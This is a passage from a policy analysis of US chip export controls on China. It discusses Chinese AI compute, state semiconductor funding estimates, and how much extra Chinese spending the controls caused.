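Training is harder to move to Chinese chips than running a finished model, because one fault can halt thousands of chips at once. Huawei's 950PR chip now supports running DeepSeek's V4. Training appears to be moving too. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained a model with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on a cluster of 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether this is technically plausible. Reuters reported that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance have begun to shift their 2027 hardware budgets towards Chinese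 chips.

Using Nvidia chips scattered across data centres also takes engineering time. The Chinese lab Moonshot reportedly trained its Kimi K3 model on Blackwell servers belonging to two Chinese companies, neither of which had enough. According to Tom's Hardware, Moonshot had to work out how to join eight-chip servers across different data centres. The White House instead said that Moonshot trained the model on banned American chips in Thailand, as Chris McGuire recounted in a discussion at the Council on Foreign Relations. In both accounts, the model depended on Nvidia hardware that the controls were meant to keep from Chinese companies.

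### What softens the penalty

China is building power stations very quickly, and *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Tian and Wen, 2026) presents its electricity supply as its main advantage in AI. If the Ascend's electricity in the opening table cost half as much, its computation would be only about 5% cheaper, because the chip makes up most of the cost. The abundance of power matters more than its price, because it lets a company like Huawei open a site the size of Horinger without waiting years for a grid connection and make up for inefficient chips by running a great many of them.

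Better models and methods probably save more. For example, SemiAnalysis reports that Chinese companies process many users' requests together in large batches and run the reading and writing stages on separate groups of chips. In November 2026 the Chinese lab Z.AI released GLM-5.4, built on a model with 750 billion parameters. By the company's own comparison, a new design lets it match models with two to three trillion. American labs can also use methods like these, so the savings don't necessarily narrow the gap in cost between the two countries.

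Chinese labs have also saved computing power through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. OpenAI and Anthropic have been getting better at preventing this, and The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that their safeguards have slowed Chinese AI development.

Subsidies shift some of the cost of computing from companies to governments. If a city government covers half of a company's electricity bill, the company pays less per unit of computation, but China still uses the same electricity and chips. Company accounts alone can therefore understate how much the controls raise costs.

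### Computing that never happens

At the costs in the opening table, a Chinese lab with $500 million to spend on a year's computing would get about 96,000 H100-equivalents with the B300 but only about 34,000 with the Ascend. The lab spends $500 million either way, so its loss would be zero under the formula for net imposed cost, even though the controls have cut the computing it can buy by almost two-thirds.

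The loss is hard to see from outside. A lab short of chips can put most of them into one flagship model, which may then score well, and give up experiments, smaller projects or some of its users. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, came close enough to the best American models to surprise many observers, Fortune (2026) reported, though a joint American and British government assessment put it closer to six months behind in cyber capabilities. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) had already warned that comparing models misses the larger American advantage, which is in total available computing.

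The labs' release schedules offer rare evidence of how limited computing affects their work. People familiar with Moonshot's plans told reporters that it usually leaves six months between major releases, and that the gap could stretch to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing. If they are right, Moonshot would then train about half as many major models. But this is a worst-case forecast from unnamed people, and some overseas computing may remain available under the new rule.

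Z.AI planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly three trillion parameters, in November 2026 but missed the date. One person familiar with its plans attributed the delay partly to safeguards against distillation, and said the new restrictions on computing could push the release into 2027. Z.AI instead released GLM-5.4, which is a quarter of the size. If GLM-5.5 never appears, Z.AI will probably spend less on computing than it had planned.

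## How much does China spend on semiconductors?

Published estimates of Chinese state funding for chips since 2014 range from a little over $100 billion to about $500 billion. Some count promised money, others count money paid out, and several count the same money twice. Other figures cover what chip companies in China spend, whatever the source of the money. Those figures matter at least as much for cost imposition, because a factory uses up the same machines and engineers whether the state or a private investor pays.

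### The Big Fund

The best-documented part of Chinese state funding for semiconductors is the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, usually called the Big Fund, which has raised money in three phases. Fortune (2024) reports the sums, and the Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), which represents American chip companies, identifies the main targets.

| Phase | Raised | Main targets |
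|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 138.7 billion yuan ($19.5 billion) | Chip factories, mostly for older kinds of chip |
| 2019 | 204.1 billion yuan ($28.7 billion) | Older kinds of chip again, plus materials |
| 2024 | 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion) | Advanced manufacturing, chipmaking tools, AI chips, high-bandwidth memory |

Other sources mostly agree on the size of the Big Fund. Caixin's *China Piles $47.5 Billion Into 'Big Fund III' to Boost Chip Development* (2024) also puts the third phase at $47.5 billion, though eeNews Europe puts the first at only 100 billion yuan. Exchange rates cause some confusion. *How Innovative Is China in Semiconductors?*, from the Washington think tank ITIF, values the first phase at $23 billion.

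The fund's three phases add up to 687 billion yuan, or about $95 billion, but China has not spent that much through it. The third phase's 344 billion yuan is the registered capital of a new company, according to TrendForce's *China’s Big Fund Phase Three Commences, Injecting 344 Billion RMB* (2024). Shareholders have committed to pay this amount and can do so over several years. By February 2025 the third phase had raised $22.8 billion for two subsidiary funds and had not yet invested directly in any chip company. The Semiconductor Industry Association treats the first two phases as fully invested because the funds had five years to invest the money. This inference is reasonable, but it does not confirm that the money was paid out.

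The central government provides only part of the money. The finance ministry is the largest shareholder in the Big Fund's third phase, with 17%, or a little under 60 billion yuan. eeNews Europe lists state-owned banks, state-owned enterprises and local authorities, including those of Shenzhen and Beijing, among the other investors. All About Industries' *China is investing significantly more money in its chip industry* reports that the fund also takes money from private investors, and that the latest phase will run for 15 years.

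The association estimates that 55% of the first phase's investments went into chip manufacturing, and 89% of that into chips of 28 nanometres or larger. So about half of the first phase paid for production that American controls largely do not restrict.

The Big Fund mostly buys shares, so it holds assets in return for its money. In June 2026, a record buyout on Shanghai's STAR Market, a stock exchange for technology companies, made it SMIC's third-largest shareholder (Cao, 2026, *China’s Big Fund becomes SMIC’s third-largest shareholder after record buyout*). If the fund later sells its shares at a good profit, the investment will have cost the state little or nothing. The subsidy in an equity investment is the return that the state gives up. If a fund puts 100 into a chipmaker and accepts a return of 4 a year when private investors would have demanded 10, the subsidy is 6 a year, though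 the headline figure is 100.

The OECD estimated how much 21 chip companies gained between 2014 and 2018 from government equity investments made on better terms than a private investor would offer. According to ITIF's summary, this subsidy was worth $5 billion to $15 billion and went to six of the companies. Four of the six were Chinese, and they received 86% of the total, or roughly $4 billion to $13 billion. Government funds had committed about $22 billion of equity to those four, so the subsidy was roughly a fifth to three-fifths of the money committed, though the two figures cover slightly different periods.

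### Local governments, banks and tax relief

Provinces and cities run their own chip funds, and there is no complete public list. Japan's trade ministry, METI, put their budgets at about 333 billion yuan ($49.4 billion) in 2017. The Semiconductor Industry Association cites an estimate of $69.4 billion for 17 local funds set up between 2015 and 2018, but warns that the data are incomplete. Shenzhen Government Online reports that the city's officials had counted 38 funds with a combined total of more than 100 billion yuan by October 2024, including private capital that the city's money had attracted.

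The state is also drawing on insurers. State-controlled China Life plans to put 4.999 billion yuan into a new 5 billion yuan chip fund (Li 2026, *China Life commits US$700M to semiconductor fund under Beijing's patient capital strategy*). Chip companies have set up their own fund of 3.91 billion yuan (Cao 2026, *China tech bets its chips on a US$577 million fund*). Both funds are far smaller than the Big Fund.

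Much of the remaining help does not go through a fund. Local governments sell chip companies cheap land and subsidise their electricity and water, and the central government reduces their income tax and tariffs on imported equipment. State banks lend to them at low interest rates. If a bank lends 10 billion yuan at 3% to a company that would otherwise have paid 5%, the subsidy is 200 million yuan a year.

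The OECD has a database that estimates grants, income tax relief and cheap loans from company accounts. For chip companies based in China, these came to nearly 10% of revenue in 2021 and 2022, compared with an average of just over 2% for chip companies worldwide since 2005. The database leaves out equity, cheap land and cheap utilities. An earlier OECD study that included equity put state support for SMIC at slightly over 40% of revenue between 2014 and 2018, against 3% or less for TSMC, Intel and Samsung. *Recent trends in semiconductor subsidies* finds that support has since risen in most regions, though Chinese companies still get the most relative to their revenue.

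China's chip sales in 2025 were 1.73 trillion yuan, according to People's Daily Online's *China prioritizes full-chain semiconductor push in new five-year plan* (2026), so the 10% is roughly 173 billion yuan, or about $24 billion. This estimate is probably too high, because the sales total counts a wafer's value twice, once when a factory sells the processed wafer to a chip designer and again when the designer sells the finished chip.

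The ratio may not apply to the whole industry either. Pekingnology's *OECD's Subsidy-Centric Narrative of China’s Emerging Industries Is Increasingly Flawed and Outdated* reports a complaint by CF40, a Chinese think tank, that the OECD's database covers only 147 Chinese companies across all industries. The complaint is fair for chips, because China had 3,243 chip design firms in 2022, by ITIF's count, and few of them can have received as much support as SMIC. The estimates are also getting harder to check, because many Chinese companies that used to list their grants one by one now publish only a total.

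Subsidy estimates leave out some costs. Chinese regulators have told data centres to use at least 50% Chinese chips, according to a second filing by the Semiconductor Industry Association, from September 2025. Beijing and Ningxia help companies buy such chips, and Chengdu and Guizhou help companies rent them. Those payments should show up in local budgets, but if a data centre has to buy chips that cost more per unit of computation, nobody records the extra cost as a subsidy.

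China's latest national plan for electronics manufacturing, published in September 2026, gives no total for chip spending. The five-year plan runs to 2030, puts chips first among its industrial priorities, and covers everything from design software to materials. Its published targets are for the whole electronics industry, which should have revenue above 30 trillion yuan by 2030 and spend 3.5% of it on research. That would be just over 1 trillion yuan a year, but it would include research on phones and batteries as well as chips.

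### What the companies spend

The firmest figure comes from SEMI, the trade association for companies that supply chipmakers. Toolmakers billed $49.3 billion for equipment sold into China in 2025, more than a third of the world total of $135.1 billion, according to SEMI (2026). The figure includes tools for factories that foreign companies such as Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC run in China, but it may miss some sales by Chinese toolmakers because SEMI gets its data from its members and a Japanese association. Those sales are no longer small. Naura, the largest Chinese toolmaker, took in 31.5 billion yuan (about $4.7 billion) in the first nine months of 2026, according to Yicai.

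Tools are only part of what a factory costs, and nobody publishes a reliable total for all capital spending on chips in China. In a February 2025 filing, the Semiconductor Industry Association reported that Chinese companies that make chips to order invested $112 for every $100 of sales, compared with $33 in the rest of the world. The second figure excludes TSMC because it invests so heavily in the most advanced chips. A company that invests more than its total sales needs outside money every year, so a good deal of this capital spending must overlap with state funding.

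Spending on chip research is harder to isolate. Huawei spent €20.7 billion on research and Intel spent €14.8 billion, according to a 2023 European Union ranking. But Huawei also develops phones, telecoms networks and software, and does not say how much of its research budget goes to chips. China's chip industry spent 7.6% of its sales on research in 2022, according to ITIF, compared with 18.8% for the American industry.

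### The estimates side by side

The Semiconductor Industry Association estimates that Chinese state grants, equity and cheap loans to the chip industry together exceed $100 billion. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 301 and China* (2026) reports over $150 billion in "announced" state funding. ITIF cites a Commerce Department estimate that China had put $150 billion into the industry over a decade. It also quotes the historian Chris Miller, who said on a podcast that Chinese governments at all levels had "probably invested the equivalent" of America's CHIPS Act virtually every year since 2014. That law set aside $52.7 billion for the American industry, so Miller's remark implies about $500 billion by 2024.

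| Source | Years | What it counts | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fortune | 2014–24 | Money raised by the Big Fund's three phases | 687 billion yuan ($95 billion) |
| METI | 2017 | Budgets of local government chip funds | $49.4 billion |
| Semiconductor Industry Association | 2015–18 | 17 local government chip funds | $69.4 billion |
| Semiconductor Industry Association | Up to early 2025 | State grants, equity and cheap loans | Over $100 billion |
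| Congressional Research Service | Since 2014 | Announced state funding | Over $150 billion |
| Commerce Department, in ITIF | About 2014–24 | State money put into the industry | $150 billion |
| Chris Miller, in ITIF | Since 2014 | Investment by all levels of government | About $53 billion a year |
| OECD | 2021–22 | Grants, tax relief and cheap loans, without equity | Nearly 10% of revenue |
| SEMI | 2025 | Chipmaking tools sold into China, including to foreign-owned plants | $49.3 billion |
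| EU ranking, in ITIF | 2023 edition | All of Huawei's research | €20.7 billion |

The $150 billion figure is somewhat suspect. ITIF and the Semiconductor Industry Association both say that China's 2014 plan for the industry called for $150 billion, but the same number also appears as money announced and as money spent. The three sources that give this figure may be repeating one number rather than confirming it independently. The Big Fund's first phase raised only about an eighth of that amount.

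Miller's estimate is more than three times the Commerce Department's. He may be right, since he includes cities and provinces whose spending is poorly recorded. But ITIF gives no breakdown of his figure, and such a total could easily count the same money several times. In a hypothetical case, the Big Fund puts 10 billion yuan into a city's chip fund, the city and private investors add 10 billion each, and the fund invests all 30 billion in a factory. The factory borrows another 30 billion and spends 60 billion, including 45 billion on tools.

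| What someone might report | Billion yuan |
|---|---|
| Big Fund's investment | 10 |
| Size of the city's fund | 30 |
| Cost of the factory | 60 |
| Tools bought | 45 |
| Total if added together | 145 |
| Money actually spent | 60 |

Governments supplied 20 billion yuan of that. The subsidy is only what they gave up by accepting poor returns, plus any discount on the loan. Each line in the table is accurate on its own.

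The real Big Fund works much like this. Its first phase invested in 33 financial firms, including local state funds, private funds and leasing companies. One company it helped finance, Sino IC Leasing, paid for $1.8 billion of equipment for a single Chinese chipmaker. That sum could appear in both companies' accounts and in SEMI's figures.

The amounts committed to the three phases of the Big Fund can be added together. Adding local funds to that total would count some money twice, because the first phase invested in local funds and local governments own part of the third. Adding state support to companies' capital spending would also count money twice, because state support pays for much of that spending.

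The semiconductor industry in China spent something like $84 billion in 2025 on tools, buildings and research, which are separate purchases and so can be added together. Tools came to $49 billion. If tools make up about three-quarters of a factory's cost, the buildings that went with them cost about $16 billion. Research at 7.6% of 2025 sales comes to about $18 billion, which is probably too high for the same reason as before. The total includes foreign companies' spending, and it does not show how much of it China would have spent without American controls.

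### How heavy is the burden?

China's GDP was about 140 trillion yuan in 2025, and its official defence budget was 1.78 trillion. At 7.2 yuan to the dollar, these come to about $19.4 trillion and $247 billion.

| Measure | Per year | Share of 2025 GDP | Relative to official defence budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| State support, Commerce Department's estimate | $15 billion | 0.08% | 6% |
| Grants, tax relief and cheap loans, from the OECD's ratio | $24 billion | 0.12% | 10% |
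| State support, Miller's estimate | $53 billion | 0.27% | 21% |
| All tools, buildings and research | $84 billion | 0.43% | 34% |

The Commerce Department and Miller averaged over years when China's economy was smaller, so their shares should be somewhat higher. Outside analysts also think China's real military spending is well above the official budget, which would lower the figures in the last column.

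China's chip spending is a large industrial programme, but even the highest of these figures is below half a percent of GDP, a tiny fraction of the share that the Soviet Union spent on its military. Much of the spending is also ordinary investment that companies hope to earn back. China's electronics manufacturers made a profit of 577.7 billion yuan (about $85 billion) in the first half of 2026, enough to cover the year's spending in the table.

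Other chipmaking countries spend far more than China relative to GDP. The table compares SEMI's figures for spending on chipmaking tools with rounded IMF estimates of GDP. The 2024 figures for Taiwan and North America come from SEMI's release of a year earlier.

| | Tools bought, 2024 | Tools bought, 2025 | 2025 purchases as a share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | $49.5 billion | $49.3 billion | 0.25% |
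| Taiwan | $16.6 billion | $31.5 billion | 3.6% |
| South Korea | $20.5 billion | $25.8 billion | 1.4% |
| North America | $13.7 billion | $10.9 billion | 0.04% of US GDP |

China buys the most chipmaking tools, but Taiwan's purchases are about 14 times larger relative to its economy. In its mid-2026 forecast, SEMI expects China to remain the largest buyer through 2028, although growth in its purchases should slow in 2026, according to EMSNow. Spending in the rest of the world is accelerating, and SEMI forecasts total sales of $165.9 billion for 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Global Semiconductor Equipment Billings Rise 45% to Record $48.84 Billion* (2026). If China's purchases stay flat, its share will fall from 36% to about 30%.

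The American row also shows that announced investment can far exceed actual spending. The Semiconductor Industry Association counted nearly $450 billion of chip projects announced in the United States by August 2024, but all of North America bought less than $25 billion of tools in 2024 and 2025 combined. Factories take years to build, and companies buy most of the tools late in the process. For the same reason, Chinese announcements are a poor guide to current spending.

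The strain shows more within the Chinese chip industry than in the economy as a whole. Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers sell worldwide and can fund much of their investment from profits, while Chinese factories that invest more than their total sales depend on patient shareholders and banks. China plans to meet 80% of its demand for chips with domestic production by 2030. Jimmy Goodrich of RAND has said that true self-sufficiency would probably take at least another $1 trillion, about 12 years of spending at the 2025 rate. Experienced engineers may be scarcer than money, and Chinese chipmakers may be absorbing them much as Soviet weapons factories absorbed scarce machinery. The spending estimates don't include those engineers.

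## How much of China's chip spending did the controls cause?

China's chip industry spent roughly $84 billion on tools, buildings and research in 2025, but only the part it would not have spent without the controls counts as a cost they imposed. Researchers can only estimate that part indirectly, by starting from what Chinese planners intended before the controls or by comparing the products and companies the controls hit with similar ones they missed.

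### Plans older than the controls

In 2006 the Chinese government adopted a long-range science plan that called for self-sufficiency in semiconductors and launched "mega projects" to achieve it. The first round of the Big Fund followed in 2014. In 2015 the Made in China 2025 industrial programme set a target for Chinese-made chips to supply 70% of the home market within ten years. According to CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, the programme's September 2015 technical roadmap called for Chinese suppliers to provide half of the process equipment for 90- to 32-nanometre chips by 2020 and 30% of it for 20- to 14-nanometre chips by 2025. It also called for them to make extreme ultraviolet lithography machines by 2030.

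The targets came with state funding. *Does "Made in China 2025" Work for China?* (Branstetter and Li, 2022) finds signs in company accounts that the programme brought Chinese firms more subsidies for innovation. The Big Fund bought shares in the toolmaker AMEC in 2015. CSIS also counts the $1.3 billion of state support that Naura received in 2021 as predating the controls. It did come before the October 2022 rules, but the United States had already put Huawei and SMIC on its Entity List by 2021, so Naura's money may have been partly a response to those listings.

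For decades before 2018, American policy was to sell China older chipmaking tools and hold back the newest ones. Some of the ambition in the 2006 plan may have been a reaction to that policy, and a projection from the early plans doesn't count any resulting spending as a cost of the controls.

The Big Fund gives a crude trend to project from. Each round was much larger than the last, but so was the Chinese economy.

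| Round | Raised (billion yuan) | China's GDP that year (trillion yuan) | Round as a share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 138.7 | 64 | 0.22% |
| 2019 | 204.1 | 99 | 0.21% |
| 2024 | 344 | 135 | 0.25% |

The Big Fund's 2019 round came after the first American measures against Huawei, but it was no larger as a share of the economy than the 2014 round. At the same share, the 2024 round would have raised about 290 billion yuan. It raised around 54 billion yuan ($7.5 billion) more than that, and this excess is a sixth of the round. The Big Fund is only one channel of state money, and spending through other channels may have changed differently. Still, judging by these figures, the government does not appear to have doubled its effort because of export controls.

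### From ZTE to October 2022

Chinese leaders' attitudes changed sharply before the October 2022 rules. In April 2018 the United States barred sales of American chips to ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment. According to CSIS, speeches by Xi Jinping and other leaders show that they saw this as a turning point. The central government told local governments to "do everything in their power" to promote the chip industry.

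Companies reacted too. In 2019 the memory chipmaker YMTC began removing American equipment from its factories, a campaign that occupied more than 800 people full time at YMTC and its suppliers. No significant American control applied to YMTC then, so it was acting on fear of future controls. That fear was an effect of American policy, but the effect is hard to date or measure because a company that prepares for a control years in advance shows no jump in spending when the control arrives. Money is also a poor measure of the campaign's burden. Even at $100,000 each, 800 people would cost only $80 million a year, but they may have been among the engineers China could least spare.

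China reacted less visibly to the October 2022 rules at first. It complained to the World Trade Organization and reportedly considered a huge new subsidy package, but did not announce one in the first months, according to CSIS's *China's New Strategy for Waging the Microchip Tech War*. The Big Fund's third round came 19 months after the rules.

Research spending by the eight largest publicly traded Chinese toolmakers supports the same conclusion. It grew very fast from 2015 to 2021 and somewhat more slowly after that. CSIS offers two possible explanations without choosing between them. By 2022 the government and the toolmakers' customers may already have been investing nearly as much as the toolmakers could absorb, while the new rules cut off the foreign parts and experts that had helped them. Or Chinese factories may have rushed to buy so many foreign tools that they temporarily bought fewer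 Chinese ones. The data leave out Huawei's toolmaking subsidiaries, which publish no accounts and may have grown the most.

### Buying tools before the door closed

Chinese chipmakers' rush to buy foreign tools is the best-measured response to the controls. Every year from 2016 to 2024, the three big American toolmakers, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, increased their sales faster in China than in the rest of the world. In July 2024 the chief executives of two Dutch toolmakers, ASML and ASM, told investors that Chinese customers were struggling to "digest" what they had bought and would probably buy less soon. Some of the machines were evidently not yet installed.

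Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino (2026), in *Throwing sand in the chips*, a working paper from the European Commission's research centre, tried to estimate how much of this trade the controls caused. They used monthly exports of 32 categories of chips, wafers and chipmaking tools from the United States, the European Union and five Asian economies between January 2017 and August 2024. For each category covered by four rounds of American controls between 2020 and 2023, they compared the change in sales to China with the change in sales of the same goods to other countries, and with the change in sales to China of related goods that no control covered. These comparisons remove the effects of worldwide booms and of any general rise or fall in Chinese buying.

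The controls cut American chip exports to China by an estimated 21% to 36%. American exports of chipmaking tools to China showed no significant change, but those from the other economies studied rose by 66%, or about $11.45 billion a year over the average before the controls. Most of the rise began about eight months after a control took effect. The EU's sales more than doubled, Singapore's rose by 94% and Japan's by 65%, while Taiwan's fell. The customs categories don't separate advanced tools from older ones, so most of the extra purchases were probably machines that China could still legally buy.

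$11.45 billion is probably too high an estimate of the extra Chinese spending. The comparison overstates the controls' effect if Chinese factories wanted more of the controlled kinds of tool for unrelated reasons, such as plants already under construction. When Bonnet and colleagues allowed for swings in Chinese demand for each broad group of products, their estimate of the increase fell to about 37%, or roughly $6.4 billion.

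Some of the increase may also be American tools shipped from other countries. In 2016, the three big American toolmakers' sales to China were about 1.1 times the value of all tools shipped there from the United States. By 2024 the ratio was 3.1, because the companies had moved shipments to factories abroad, such as those of Applied Materials and KLA in Singapore. When a Chinese factory buys an American machine from Singapore instead of California, recorded imports from Singapore rise, but China spends nothing extra.

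Buying a machine early also costs much less than buying an extra one. Suppose a Chinese factory buys $100 million of tools in 2023 that it had planned to buy in 2025. If money costs it 4% a year, buying early costs it about $8 million, plus storage and any value the tools lose in the meantime. If all of the $11.45 billion was early buying of this kind, the controls cost China around $1 billion for each year of such purchases. Early buying should also lead to a slump later, when factories use up their stocks. The slump that the two Dutch executives predicted had not come by the end of 2025, and China's tool purchases that year almost matched those of 2024. Either the factories kept stockpiling or they needed the machines.

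Chinese chip production somewhat supports the second reading. Bonnet and colleagues report that China's share of world output jumped by as much as 18 percentage points during 2023. They think the likely cause was new factories that the state had been planning for years, and they do not present the jump as an effect of the controls. A factory that opened in 2023 was almost certainly under construction before October 2022.

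### Companies on the Entity List

Most other research compares Chinese companies on the Entity List with similar companies that are not on it. If the controls forced China to spend more on technology, spending should rise first at the sanctioned companies.

Studies disagree on whether export controls increase research and innovation in China. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that research rose steeply after an older control, a 2007 rule on goods with military uses. *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* (2024) and *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China* (2025) also report increases. *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D* (Hayakawa and Yang, 2025) found no change, and *Technological Decoupling?*, a World Bank paper by Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, found that sanctioned companies produced fewer and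 weaker patents. *Research on the Influence of Export Control on Chinese Enterprise Innovation* (Yu, Wang and Zhang, 2022) found that controls did harm in the short run but spurred companies' own innovation in the long run.

| Study | Companies studied | Effect on research or patents |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Importers of goods covered by the 2007 rule | Research spending up 49%, patents up 41% |
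| Yu and colleagues | Publicly traded, 2010–17 | Research squeezed at first, own innovation up later |
| Cao and colleagues | Added to the Entity List in 2013–19 | Fewer patents, of lower quality |
| *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* | Publicly traded manufacturers, 2013–22 | Research relative to company size up 17% a year later |
| Hayakawa and Yang | Publicly traded, 2015–22 | Research spending unchanged |
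| *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China* | Publicly traded, 2017–22 | Research and patent applications up |

Part of the disagreement arises because several studies measure research spending as a share of a company's total assets, and that share rises when the assets shrink. Hayakawa and Yang found that sanctioned companies' assets fell by about 6% while their research spending stayed the same. That alone would raise the ratio by about 6%, which accounts for some, but not most, of the 17% in the table.

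Hayakawa and Yang found that the US government was more likely to sanction productive companies that already received large subsidies, and such companies might have raised their research spending anyway. They therefore matched each sanctioned company with an unsanctioned one that had been similar before the sanctions. They found no significant change in research spending with or without matching, so matching does not explain why other studies found increases. Matching does make their estimate more believable than those studies' for the years since 2018, but their data end in 2022 and so barely cover the October 2022 rules.

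None of these methods can detect a response by the whole industry. If ZTE's troubles frightened sanctioned and unsanctioned companies alike into spending more, comparing the two groups would not reveal the increase. There is some evidence that sanctions affect companies beyond their targets. *Mapping U.S.–China Technology Decoupling* (Han, Jiang and Mei, 2024) found that sanctions hurt the targeted companies and their customers, but that companies upstream of the targets became more productive and more original in their research. A finding of no difference between the groups therefore sets no upper limit on how much the controls raised spending across China as a whole.

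The subsidy results are less ambiguous. Hayakawa and Yang found that government subsidies to sanctioned companies rose by about 23% in the first year. The increase went mainly to companies whose licence applications American officials refuse by default, while companies with a better chance of getting licences built up inventories instead. The extra subsidies were a direct cost of the controls to the Chinese state, but the increase lasted only one year.

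*Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) looked at company size instead of research. It compared 149 sanctioned companies, both private and publicly traded, with similar companies between 2012 and 2024. On average, sanctions cut revenue by 58%, total assets by 36% and employment by 33%, and left solvency about the same. The study included only companies with at least three years of accounts after they were sanctioned, so it leaves out those that collapsed quickly and may understate the damage.

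These losses are large, but they are mostly not extra spending. If customers left a sanctioned company for another Chinese supplier, as the researchers think some may have, the company lost revenue but China as a whole did not. The companies were also small, with average revenue of about 700 million yuan ($100 million) before the sanctions, so their losses are weak evidence about Huawei or SMIC, which account for much more of the spending. The results on productivity also conflict, since Hayakawa and Yang found that output per worker rose after sanctions, whereas sales fell faster than staff numbers in the sample of Albertson and colleagues.

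### Progress where the problems are easier

CSIS argues that the difficulty of the technology and the state of the market predict China's progress towards self-sufficiency better than the controls do, though people on both sides of the debate often treat that progress as a measure of what the controls provoked. In a 2024 review, the investment research firm Bernstein expected China to beat its Made in China 2025 targets for designing and manufacturing chips but perhaps to miss those for tools and materials, which are harder to master. China came to dominate solar cells and the machines that make them, though the United States never controlled exports of those machines. Naura makes machines for both solar cells and chips, but in chips it leads only its domestic rivals. Chinese toolmakers supplied about 10% to 15% of the chipmaking tools bought in China in 2023.

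This is good evidence against the claim that controls always speed up China's progress. It is weaker evidence that they make no difference, because the United States aimed the controls at the areas where it was furthest ahead, which are also the hardest. Slow progress in those areas could come from the difficulty, the controls or both. Slow progress also doesn't mean low spending. A country can spend heavily on extreme ultraviolet lithography for ten years and make little progress, which would be the ideal result for cost imposition.

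CSIS concludes that no change in American policy would now persuade China to give up its goal. If so, the controls add little to China's willingness to spend, and they impose costs on China mainly by making that goal more expensive to reach without foreign parts and advice.

### Paying Huawei instead of Nvidia

When a Chinese company buys an Ascend chip instead of an Nvidia one, the whole price counts as spending on Chinese chips. Without the controls, most of that money would have gone to Nvidia. The controls have cost the company only the difference between what it paid and what Nvidia would have charged for the same computing.

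Huawei's production for 2026 is about 880,000 H100-equivalents. At the Ascend 950DT's cost of $14,580 a year per H100-equivalent, buyers would pay about $12.8 billion a year to own and run all of it. The same computing would cost $4.6 billion a year at the $5,220 of Nvidia's B300, so only $8.2 billion of the $12.8 billion is extra cost.

Even $8.2 billion may overstate the loss to China. Some of what buyers overpay goes to Huawei's profits and its engineers' wages, whereas Nvidia's profit would have left the country. Part of the switch away from Nvidia is also Beijing's own choice, as its limits on H200 imports showed. However, the estimate leaves out computing that Chinese companies would have bought from Nvidia and now do without, which would add to the loss.

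Adding the $8.2 billion to the industry's spending on factories would count some money twice, because the price of an Ascend chip already covers part of the cost of the factory that made it.

### What the money would have bought

Schelling's objection applies even to spending that the controls clearly caused. Such spending weakens China as a rival only if the money would otherwise have gone to something its rivals fear. There is little direct evidence of where the money would otherwise have gone, and the company studies above do not examine this.

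Chip spending did not visibly slow the growth of China's official military budget, which rose by about 7% a year both before and after October 2022. That budget omits a good deal of military spending, and it might have grown faster without the chip programme, but no published evidence suggests that China's military gave up ships or missiles to pay for chip factories.

Local governments and state banks probably gave up more. They provide much of the money, and a city that subsidises a chip plant has less to spend on everything else. Hayakawa and Yang doubt that the state can keep supporting sanctioned companies as the Entity List grows. It is not known what cities cut to pay for the subsidies. Cuts to schools and pensions would leave Chinese citizens worse off without making the United States safer.

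Banks, insurers and private investors supplied much of the rest from the country's savings. China's property market has slumped since 2021, so some of that money might otherwise have gone into low-yielding bonds or unneeded apartment blocks. In that case, putting it into chip factories would have cost China very little, even if the factories earn poor returns.

The clearest displacement happened inside the chip industry. CSIS finds that the controls changed what Chinese factories bought more than how much they bought. The factories bought fewer advanced tools than they would have otherwise and more tools for older kinds of chip. Sanctioned companies also ran down their reserves, and cash holdings fell by about half in the sample of Albertson and colleagues. Both effects are unwelcome to China, but the shift to older tools happened because the United States refused to sell the advanced ones,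 and it would have happened even if the controls had not raised Chinese spending at all.

### A rough share

The trade and company studies give a rough range for the spending caused by the controls since October 2022. The low estimate counts only the stricter figure for extra foreign tools and assumes they needed no new buildings. The high estimate uses the larger figure for tools, adds buildings in the usual proportion, and assumes that research spending across the whole industry rose by the 17% found for sanctioned companies.

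| Extra spending in 2025 | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign tools | $6.4 billion | $11.5 billion |
| Buildings for them | 0 | $3.8 billion |
| Research | 0 | $2.6 billion |
| Total | $6.4 billion | $17.9 billion |
| Share of the $84 billion spent | 8% | 21% |

The recent controls probably account for between a tenth and a fifth of what China's chip industry now spends. This assumes that their effect on tool purchases, which Bonnet and colleagues measured up to August 2024, lasted through 2025. If firms would have made many of those purchases later anyway, the lasting share is lower, perhaps close to zero.

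There is no defensible range for how much Chinese chip spending was caused by all US actions since the 2018 ZTE cutoff. Fear of American controls had already shaped the plans of the Chinese government and much of the industry before the October 2022 rules, so there was no unaffected group left for comparison.

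## Does the extra spending weaken China or build its industry?

China may get back much of the money that the controls push it into spending, and perhaps more than it spent, because a chip factory sells its output, trains engineers, and can supply an army as well as a phone maker. This is the most damaging difference from the Cold War case, since the Soviet missile batteries that guarded against American bombers earned nothing.

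### Practice and customers

Chipmakers' costs fall with practice. Engineers look for defects in the wafers they run and adjust the machines, so a factory's yield tends to rise as it processes more wafers. Economists call this learning by doing and measure it with a learning rate, the percentage by which unit cost falls whenever total past output doubles. At a learning rate of 20%, a chip that costs $200 to make at first costs $160 once total output has doubled, and $128 once it has doubled again.

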